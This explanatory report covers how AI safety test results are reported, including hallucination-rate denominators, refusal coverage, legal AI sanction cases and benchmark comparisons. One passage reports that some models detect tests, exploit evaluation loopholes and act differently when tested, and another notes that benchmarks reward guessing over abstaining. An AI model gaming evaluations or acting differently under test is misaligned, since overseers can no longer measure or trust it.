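# Reporting the Test Results and Remaining Limits of AI Safety Systems to Customers and Regulators

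## What is reported, to whom, and why it is hard

Companies that sell AI products to professionals supply statements about how those products fail. A law firm or hospital reads these statements before buying, and a regulator may ask for them at any time. They mostly cover the product's safety system, the parts meant to prevent harmful or false output. In a product based on a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions), the safety system usually consists of training that makes the model refuse some requests, filters on what users type and what the model returns, and software that checks answers against sources.

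The reports take three forms. A hallucination rate is how often the product states something false or unsupported as fact. Refusal coverage is the share of prohibited requests that it refuses. A list of known failure modes describes the recurring ways in which it goes wrong. Developers of large models publish much of this at release in a system card, which covers the model's tests, safeguards and limits. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

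Reporting is hard because a test yields a few hundred judgements about responses to chosen questions under chosen conditions, while the reader wants to know how the system will behave next month, when other people ask it different questions.

### The basic terms and a hypothetical product

Suppose a company sells law firms an AI research assistant. A lawyer types a question, and the assistant searches a library of statutes and court decisions and writes an answer with citations. The company is the provider (the organisation that supplies the AI system), and the law firm is the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work). Before release, the provider tests the assistant on 500 legal questions. The assistant answers 390 correctly, makes a false or unsupported statement in 60 answers, and abstains on the other 50 by saying it does not know. It also has a filter for prohibited requests,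 meaning requests it must refuse under the provider's policy.

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it relies on. Definitions vary, and the differences matter a good deal in law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, describes hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). That wording does not obviously cover a true statement whose citation fails to support it. Some judges use the word even more narrowly. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, contrasted "hallucinations" featuring fictitious cases with the false quotations from real cases that a lawyer had submitted. In September 2026, a federal judge in Colorado made finer distinctions, separating citations that named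 the wrong court from citations that identified the case correctly but misdescribed it, in one instance stating the opposite of the actual outcome, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026).

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a sanctions ruling from the Fifth Circuit appeals court, Elrod (2026) observed that AI errors in briefs often consist of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real decisions, which are harder to recognise than invented decisions. A provider that counts only nonexistent cases as hallucinations could therefore publish a very low hallucination rate for a tool that regularly misquotes real ones. Readers need to know which definition a provider used to interpret its rate.

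Every rate also has a denominator, the total that failures are divided by. For the hypothetical assistant, the provider could divide the 60 bad answers by all 500 questions or only by the number the assistant answered. The provider could instead count individual statements, since one answer may contain ten statements and only one may be wrong. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Because the 500 questions are a sample of the many more that lawyers will ask, the result needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the test result and sample size.

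More precisely, refusal coverage is the share of policy-prohibited requests in a stated test set that the system refuses. The test set must be stated because a filter that stops every blunt request may miss the same request in disguise. The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request. For example, a defence lawyer may ask how a fraud worked, and the filter may block the question as if it were a request for help committing fraud. How much either error matters in practice depends on the base rate of harmful requests, meaning how common they are in real use. They are presumably rare in a law firm, but a test set may consist almost entirely of them.

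A failure mode is a recurring way in which the system goes wrong under describable conditions. One familiar example is inventing a rule. In April 2025, a support chatbot at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, told a developer that each subscription worked on only one device. PYMNTS reports that the company had no such policy. Safeguards eliminate some failure modes. Weaknesses that remain after all safeguards are in place are called residual limitations, and the term also covers whatever nobody tested. If none of the hypothetical assistant's 500 questions covered tax law, its reliability on tax law would be a residual limitation, even if it proved excellent.

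Finally, an over-claim is a statement about reliability that is stronger than the evidence supports. The best-known example in this field is some vendors' promise of a "hallucination-free" legal tool.

### The two readers

A professional customer has to decide whether to use the tool, what to use it for, and how much of its output to check. In a law firm, how much to check is probably the most important decision. Checking every citation uses up part of the time the tool saves, and checking none exposes the firm to the penalties described below.

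Official guidance on how much to check is disputed. In 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, issued an ethics opinion saying that a generative AI tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for reliance. A commentator in The National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. The Sixth Circuit judges did not go that far, but they wrote that lawyers must know how a technology can contribute to inaccuracies even when a trusted legal provider sells it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives some support to the idea behind the guidance, reporting that specialised legal tools appear more reliable than general chatbots, though they too hallucinate. To decide which citations it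 can leave unread, a firm also needs an error rate for the kind of question its own lawyers ask and some idea of what the errors look like.

Public bodies are also customers. They buy through formal procurement, often with a factsheet from the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports interviews with government agencies about these factsheets, including whether they speed up the screening of products. The title reflects customers' suspicion that a document written by the seller is marketing rather than disclosure.

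A regulator has to decide whether a provider's claim is true and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can settle the first question, at least in principle, by examining the test questions and regrading some of the responses. The second requires a judgement about harm and benefit that test results don't contain. The risk can be too high even when the claim is true, for instance when a tool rarely fails but its failures all affect the same vulnerable group of users.

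People who read test reports differ a good deal in what they can make of them. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 technical and policy readers about interpreting evaluation results. Some ran AI evaluations inside government agencies, and another was a policy assistant in European politics. An agency evaluator can ask for the raw responses, while the assistant will more likely have to rely on a page of text. Both face the obstacle that developers often keep control of key information, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* mentions.

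### Who pays when the output is wrong

The deployer usually bears the loss from an error, and sometimes its clients do. A small Canadian case set the pattern. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

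Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The sum is small, but the reasoning applies to any company that gives its customers a chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision contains nothing about how often it made mistakes or whether anyone had tested it.

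Lawyers are in a harder position than Moffatt because their profession requires them to check. In *Farris*, the court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The briefs cited real authorities, but three quotations appeared in none of them, and the principal brief described a decision as a reversal when it had upheld the sentence increase at issue. The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and forwarded its opinion for possible disciplinary proceedings. His client, who was in prison, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The court imposed no penalty on Thomson Reuters, which was not a party.

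The harshest of the 2026 rulings punished a client directly. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla found that the lawyer Steven Feldman had filed false citations three times, twice after the court had begun asking about the first set. She entered default judgment against the company he represented, so it lost without a hearing of its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's likely remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice. In October the judge also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

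An exchange at Feldman's hearing bears on error rates in general, because it shows that a court counts each invented case and does not accept a favourable percentage as a defence. When Judge Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases did not exist, Feldman corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. She conceded the arithmetic but replied that this was still 14 too many.

Other penalties vary widely. Elrod fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 21 fabrications and misstatements, and added that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been candid. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings. It held about 1,200 in April 2026 and more than 2,000 by mid-November,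 according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most of the rulings concern people who represented themselves.

Nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so these totals can't be converted into a rate. The database also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The growth is not evidence that the tools have got worse, since it could come from more use, closer scrutiny by judges, worse checking, or some mixture of these.

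The rulings above are relevant because they determined who bears the loss, though none of them depended on a provider's published error rate either. If a firm checks less because it has read a low hallucination rate and then files a false quotation, it will still answer to the court. Whether it can recover anything from the provider will depend largely on their contract. Some businesses now insure against the risk, and Lloyd's of London introduced cover for losses from AI errors in May 2025.

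### From test to decision

To test an AI safety system, someone chooses the cases, runs them, grades the responses, divides the number of failures by a total and summarises the result. Someone else then reads the summary and acts on it. Information can be lost at each of these seven steps, and the reader of the summary usually cannot tell where.

The first risk is that the test does not resemble real use. If the provider of the hypothetical assistant took its 500 questions from settled areas of law, and the firm's lawyers mostly ask about last month's decisions, the 390 correct answers do not measure how well the assistant handles the lawyers' questions. According to CADE, one finding of the international report is that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how systems behave afterwards.

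The provider may also test with settings that customers do not get, such as a longer search before each answer. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Their main concern is that dangerous abilities could go undetected. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models also change their behaviour when they detect a test. For the hypothetical assistant, this seems more likely to distort the test of its filter than the test on legal questions, because a string of prohibited requests looks like a test, while a question about contract law looks like ordinary work.

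Grading loses whatever the grader cannot see. A grader who merely confirmed that each cited case exists would have passed all of the quotations in Howe's briefs. The judges found the errors because they read the decisions. The 60 bad answers in the hypothetical test are thus the 60 that the grader caught, and the true number may be higher. (It may also be lower, if the grader marked sound answers as wrong.)

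The error rate counts every wrong answer equally. An answer with a wrong date and an answer that reverses the outcome of a case each add one to the count, although only the second is likely to cause a client to lose an appeal. Readers also can't tell how the provider treated the 50 abstentions unless it states the denominator.

Summaries tend to drop definitions and test conditions first. For example, a sentence in the press release that AAP carried for the international report describes failures like hallucinations as having become less common, without giving a rate or a definition. The statement may well be right, but a law firm could not use it to decide anything.

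The reading step is hard partly for psychological reasons. CADE mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reader may also apply an average to an unusual case. The lawyer with an obscure question about maritime liens has no particular reason to expect the rate that the hypothetical assistant achieved over all 500.

Accurate information may not change what people do, even when it reaches the right person. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the decisions or misrepresented. Feldman likewise put his brief through three rounds of review by AI programs without checking the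 citations himself. Even a firm that acts sensibly on a test result also has to watch for updates to the product. If the provider of the hypothetical assistant replaces the underlying model a month after the test, the 500 responses will have come from a model the firm no longer uses.

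## Hallucination rates: what is counted and what it is divided by

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and the provider chooses both what to count and what to divide it by. Of 500 questions, the hypothetical research assistant gave correct answers to 390 and bad answers to 60, and abstained on 50. Depending on those choices, the provider could publish a rate of 54.5%, 12%, 1.7% or 0.6% for the same test without stating anything untrue.

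### False, unsupported and severe

A legal answer can fail in what it asserts or in how it cites. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, grade the two separately in their test of commercial legal research tools. They first ask whether a response is correct, meaning accurate and relevant to the question. If it is, they look at the citations. They call a correct response grounded if its key propositions refer to legal authorities that support them, misgrounded if the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply, and ungrounded if the key propositions have no citation at all. Their rate is

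hallucination rate = (incorrect responses + misgrounded responses) / all queries

The count excludes ungrounded responses because they contain no false claim about a source. Magesh and colleagues group them with refusals as "incomplete". To illustrate misgrounding, they imagine a tool that correctly reports a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning. A lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would be in trouble for citing a case that doesn't support the claim.

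A count of invented cases alone would have missed one wrong answer from Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product. The researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It described a real case with a real citation, but another judge wrote the opinion.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant gives 60 bad answers to 500 questions. Three cite a case that does not exist, 17 misstate the law, and 40 state the law correctly but cite a decision that does not support it. The hallucination rate is 0.6% if only invented cases count, 4% if misstatements of the law also count, and 12% if all 60 bad answers count.

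The provider could also count only severe errors, say those that would change a lawyer's advice:

severe hallucination rate = answers with a severe error / all questions

If 15 of the 60 bad answers meet that test, the rate is 3%. A law firm might well find this figure more useful than the 12%. But a narrow definition of "severe" can leave out many errors. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, also advertised a "severe hallucination rate." Without a written definition of severity and the rate for all errors, a reader can't tell whether a low rate reflects an accurate product or a narrow definition.

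### Statements or whole responses

So far each answer counts once, however many errors it contains. The alternative is to split answers into individual statements and grade every one:

response-level rate = answers with at least one bad statement / all answers

statement-level rate = bad statements / all statements

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's 450 answers contain 4,500 statements, of which 75 are false or unsupported. The statement-level rate is 1.7%. Those 75 statements are in the same 60 bad answers, so the response-level rate is 13.3%.

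The gap grows with the length of the answers. If each statement independently has a probability *q* of being bad, an answer with *n* statements contains at least one bad statement with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 1.7% per statement, that comes to about 15% for ten statements and about 40% for thirty. (The hypothetical assistant does slightly better than the formula because some of its errors fall in the same answer.)

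In Magesh and colleagues' test, the tool with the highest hallucination rate, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. They point out that a longer answer has more chances for error and takes longer to check. Length was only part of the explanation, since the Westlaw tool also made reasoning errors about sources it had correctly found.

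A response-level rate therefore somewhat penalizes thorough tools. But a provider can lower a statement-level rate by padding answers. If the hypothetical assistant opened every answer with ten correct but unneeded sentences, its statement-level rate would halve, while the lawyer would still face the same 75 errors. For someone deciding whether to file a document, the response-level rate is probably more relevant, because one false quotation is enough for a sanction.

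### What to do with the abstentions

The denominator matters most when a system sometimes declines to answer. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *I* the number of incorrect answers and *A* the number of abstentions.

| Bad answers divided by | Formula | Hypothetical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | *I* / (*C* + *I* + *A*) | 60 / 500 = 12% |
| Questions answered | *I* / (*C* + *I*) | 60 / 450 = 13.3% |
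| Questions not answered correctly | *I* / (*I* + *A*) | 60 / 110 = 54.5% |

If a lawyer's question resembles those in the test, it has a 12% chance of getting a bad answer. When the assistant answers rather than abstains, the chance that the answer is bad is 13.3%, which is the figure to use when deciding how much to check. When the assistant fails to produce a correct answer, it produces a bad one 54.5% of the time and abstains the rest of the time.

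Each of these can mislead on its own. Dividing by all questions makes a system that rarely answers look more accurate than it is. If a very cautious version of the assistant answered only 100 of the 500 questions and got 20 wrong, its rate over all questions would be 4%, a third of the original figure, even though one in five of its answers would be wrong.

Dividing by the questions not answered correctly has odder effects. If an update turns 30 of the 50 abstentions into correct answers and changes nothing else, the assistant is plainly better, but its rate rises from 54.5% to 75% because the same 60 errors are divided by 80 instead of 110. On this measure, a system that answers 500 questions and gets one wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that abstains on every question has a rate of zero.

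### AA-Omniscience and the 59% figure

This last denominator matters because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses it for its published hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of factual recall behind those rates. Each model receives 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, with no search tool or documents to consult. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

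A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

"Hallucination" here means a wrong answer to a short question. The test does not require sources, so it cannot detect the misgrounded citations that make up most of the hypothetical assistant's errors.

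Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a hallucination rate of 50% in late October 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% in November. Both were tested at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model do the most work before answering. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, two Google models have much lower rates, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

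GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and abstained or was partly right on the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a 59% hallucination rate is wrong on 59% of the other 40%, or about 24% of all questions.

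For Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the published scores are enough to work this out. The benchmark's headline number is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Write *c* and *i* for those two shares, *N* for the net score as a fraction and *h* for the hallucination rate. Then *N* = *c* − *i* and *h* = *i* / (1 − *c*), which together give

*c* = (*N* + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

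Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, answered about 65% of all questions correctly and about 17% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Leaving out partial answers, about 21% of the answers Opus 5.5 gave were wrong, against 7% for Carbon. These figures are approximate because they are derived from rounded published scores. Carbon is still much safer, but Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly, so a firm that checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer it.

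A large difference in published rates sometimes almost disappears after conversion. In the 2025 results that Jackson and colleagues report, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high setting, had a rate of 81%. However, Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. Again leaving out partial answers, those figures imply that roughly 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku abstained much more often, which is an advantage, but it was no more reliable when it did answer.

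A model can also have a very low hallucination rate while knowing very little. Before the benchmark's October 2026 revision, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that was far from the top for accuracy.

The revision also complicates comparisons over time. It removed questions that had become too easy and no longer separated the models, and most net scores fell although the models had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, before the revision. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November came after it, so the two figures do not establish that the newer model guesses more.

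### With and without search

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall unaided. The hypothetical assistant searches a law library before it answers, so its customers need a rate measured with the search switched on. The formula stays the same, but the provider should run the test twice if it wants to credit the search with an improvement:

relative reduction = 1 − (rate with search / rate without search)

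If the hypothetical assistant gave bad answers to 200 of the 500 questions without search and to 60 with it, the rate would fall from 40% to 12%. The provider could truthfully advertise 70% fewer hallucinations. A customer who saw only that claim would not learn that the assistant still gave bad answers to 12% of the questions.

A customer also cannot apply a rate measured without search to a product that uses search. Search supplies facts that the model lacks, which should lower the rate. It also creates errors that a model working from memory cannot make, such as misreading a retrieved document or relying on a decision that a higher court has since overruled. The second effect is usually smaller, but only a test of the finished product can measure it.

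### Why ignoring abstention rewards guessing

Most AI tests report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and treat an abstention exactly like a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.)

Their account begins with a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a birthday once or never can hardly tell the right date from a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has just finished this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

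Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but even there "I don't know" might score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

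The hypothetical assistant's accuracy is 78%. Suppose the provider retrains it to guess on the 50 questions where it used to abstain, and 10 of the guesses are right. Accuracy rises to 80%, so the new version looks like an improvement on a leaderboard of accuracy scores, even though the number of bad answers rises from 60 to 100.

Their remedy is to put a penalty for wrong answers into existing tests and to state it in the instructions. The test names a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer then costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

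*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The best strategy is therefore to answer when confidence exceeds the stated level and to abstain otherwise. At a level of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3 and at 90% it is 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, apparently a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

With a penalty of 1, the original assistant scores 390 − 60 = 330 and the guessing version scores 400 − 100 = 300, so the order reverses. With a penalty of 9, the original scores −150, while a product that never answers scores 0. A firm that considers a bad answer nine times as harmful as a good one is useful shouldn't use the assistant without checking its output.

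The net score in AA-Omniscience in effect deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure how strongly developers respond to it, so their explanation for why hallucinations persist is plausible but unproven. Some later evidence suggests that abstention can change a lot without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, against 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had started to reward abstention in training, though the scores alone are not enough to tell whether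 it did.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favours a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. A provider that tunes a legal assistant to maximise accuracy on such a test may therefore make it worse for lawyers, even if it can search a perfect library.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The most thorough public test of commercial legal tools is still the one by Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, which began as a check on advertising. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval, in which the software fetches documents for the model to work from, reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

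The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them in March 2024, publicly filing the questions and the study plan before running the test. This prevented them from later choosing the questions that made the tools look worst. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for blocking the sunlight from someone's solar panels.

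They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves, using the definition of hallucination given above. To check the grading, another person regraded 48 responses without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85.4% of them. That is respectable for legal judgements, but careful graders still disagreed about roughly one answer in seven.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, answered 65% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 18%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three did better than GPT-4, which the researchers ran without search for comparison.

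The choice of denominator greatly affects the hallucination rate for Ask Practical Law AI. Leaving out incomplete answers raises the rate for Lexis+ AI only from 17% to about 21%, but it raises the rate for Ask Practical Law AI to nearly half. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate over all questions mainly because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Magesh and colleagues ran a similar comparison using only direct responses and found that the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

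Some of the errors were glaring. The Westlaw tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. In several answers, it reported the opposite of what a court had decided. The tools did comparatively well on questions with false premises, and Lexis+ AI sometimes corrected the user's mistake and cited the right authority. They were less accurate on the kinds of questions that lawyers actually ask.

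The study's choice of Thomson Reuters product was disputed because the first release covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by the company's own lawyers rather than court decisions in general. Comparing it with Lexis+ AI, which searches cases and statutes, was arguably unfair. Magesh and colleagues reply that they had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times and that the company had refused each time. They also note that the company marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first release, and the researchers ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research in May 2024. In this fairer comparison, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

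LexisNexis responded by narrowing its claim. When it released a second version of its tool, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In this sense, a citation is hallucination-free if its link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues accept that this narrower claim may be true but object that it is nearly useless, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would satisfy it. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025 in 2024, which would break even the narrow promise. The larger problem is that few lawyers would have read the original advertisement so narrowly.

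The percentages describe products as they stood in the spring of 2024 and may not reflect what the companies sell now. LexisNexis had already replaced its version by the time the study appeared in a journal. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, not to estimate how often lawyers encounter them in ordinary use. That estimate would require knowing what lawyers ordinarily ask, which only the vendors know.

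### Later tests of longer legal work

By 2026 many legal products planned a task, ran several searches, read the results and drafted a document. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such systems on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. A grading model checked each complete run, including the searches and intermediate reasoning, for 27 types of error. Nineteen concern the law itself, such as citing a nonexistent statute or applying the wrong deadline, and eight concern how the system worked, such as misreading a search result.

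They report two main measures:

frequency = runs with at least one error / all runs

density = average, over all runs, of (error types that occurred / error types that could have occurred)

The frequency ranged from 89% to 99%, and the density for errors of law ranged from 26% to 36%. Like a response-level rate, frequency counts a run with one wrong paragraph number the same as a run with ten kinds of error. Density reflects the variety of errors but not their number, so five invented statutes in one run count as only one type of error.

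The test's design pushes up the 89% frequency, which would be alarming in a product. For the multiple-choice and similar questions, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. The grader also reads the whole run, so a system that reaches the right conclusion can still count as having hallucinated on the way. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in the test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results are better evidence about kinds of error than about how often a law firm would encounter them.

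Artificial Analysis treats severity more strictly in its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice, and a panel of three judges grades the work. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is close to how a court would treat it. But the score also reflects other shortcomings, so a reader can't recover a hallucination rate from it.

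### Whether the measure changes the ranking

One could object that much of this hardly matters to a buyer, because if every measure ranks the same product first, a firm can choose by any of them and ignore the exact percentages. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It reports a test in which three models were asked who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers.

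An answer to such a question can be partly right, so they scored it in several ways. Let *M* be the number of correct names, *H* the number of invented names and *U* the number of real authors left out. Their three main measures are

HR₁ = 1 − *M* / max(*M* + *H*, *M* + *U*)

HR₂ = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*)

HR₃ = 2*HU* / ((*M* + *H*)*U* + (*M* + *U*)*H*)

HR₁ compares the number of correct names with the length of the longer list. HR₂ is the share of errors among all the names on either list. HR₃ is high only when a model both invents and omits names. Across the thousands of papers, the three rates had correlations of at least 0.98 with one another and ranked the scientific fields in the same order.

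The formulas do not guarantee this agreement. If a model names three real authors, invents five and omits none, HR₁ and HR₂ are both 0.625 and HR₃ is zero. Such cases had little effect on the totals because the models tended to invent and omit names at nearly the same rate, with an average difference of 0.007 across the groups of papers. The measures could easily disagree on a task where systems invent a lot and omit little.

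More importantly, the prompt demanded a list of names and gave the models no way to abstain, so the experiment cannot test the choice that moved the hypothetical assistant's rate from 12% to 54.5%. When models can abstain, rankings do change with the measure. On the current AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the best accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. In the Stanford test, Ask Practical Law AI was close to Lexis+ AI over all questions but far behind it when incomplete answers were excluded. The order can shift slightly even without abstentions. Zhou and colleagues report that one system had the lowest frequency of legal errors and another the lowest density.

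On the same 500 questions, a hypothetical competitor gives 440 correct answers and 55 bad ones, and abstains on 5. Its rate of bad answers is lower than the research assistant's over all questions (11% against 12%) and over questions answered (11.1% against 13.3%), but much higher over questions not answered correctly (91.7% against 54.5%). Each company could publish the measure on which it does better, and a law firm comparing the two brochures might not notice that the percentages have different denominators.

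Publishing the counts would mostly solve this. A system card that gives 390 correct answers, 60 bad answers and 50 abstentions lets a reader calculate all three rates and compare them with a competitor's, if both companies used the same questions and the same definition of a bad answer.

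## Refusal coverage: harmful requests stopped and legitimate requests blocked

A hallucination rate covers the questions that the hypothetical research assistant should answer. Its filter deals with the ones it should turn away, and the filter's two errors, missed prohibited requests and over-refusals, have separate denominators:

refusal coverage = prohibited test requests refused / all prohibited test requests

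over-refusal rate = legitimate test requests refused / all legitimate test requests

Suppose the provider tests the filter on 1,000 prohibited requests and 2,000 legitimate ones. The filter refuses 970 of the prohibited requests and 40 of the legitimate ones, so its refusal coverage is 97% and its over-refusal rate is 2%.

A provider should report refusal coverage and the over-refusal rate together, because it is easy to get a perfect score on either one alone. A program that refused every request would have a refusal coverage of 100%, and a product with no safeguards would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

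### Moving the threshold

A typical filter gives each request a score for how likely it is to be prohibited and blocks everything above a threshold, which the provider chooses. A low threshold catches more prohibited requests, along with more innocent questions that happen to resemble them. The hypothetical filter might perform like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Prohibited requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
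|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 995 of 1,000 (99.5%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| 0.5 | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| 0.8 | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) |

A defence lawyer who asks how a client's fraud worked would probably get an answer at 0.8 and be refused at 0.2. All three rows describe the same filter, so a provider could quote 99.5% to a regulator and 0.2% to a law firm. Both figures would come from a real test, but at different settings, so no customer could get both at once.

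To stop a larger share of harmful requests and block a smaller share of legitimate ones, the provider needs a filter that tells them apart more accurately. The provider can also narrow its policy so that fewer requests count as prohibited, which reduces the number of blocks even if the filter is no more accurate.

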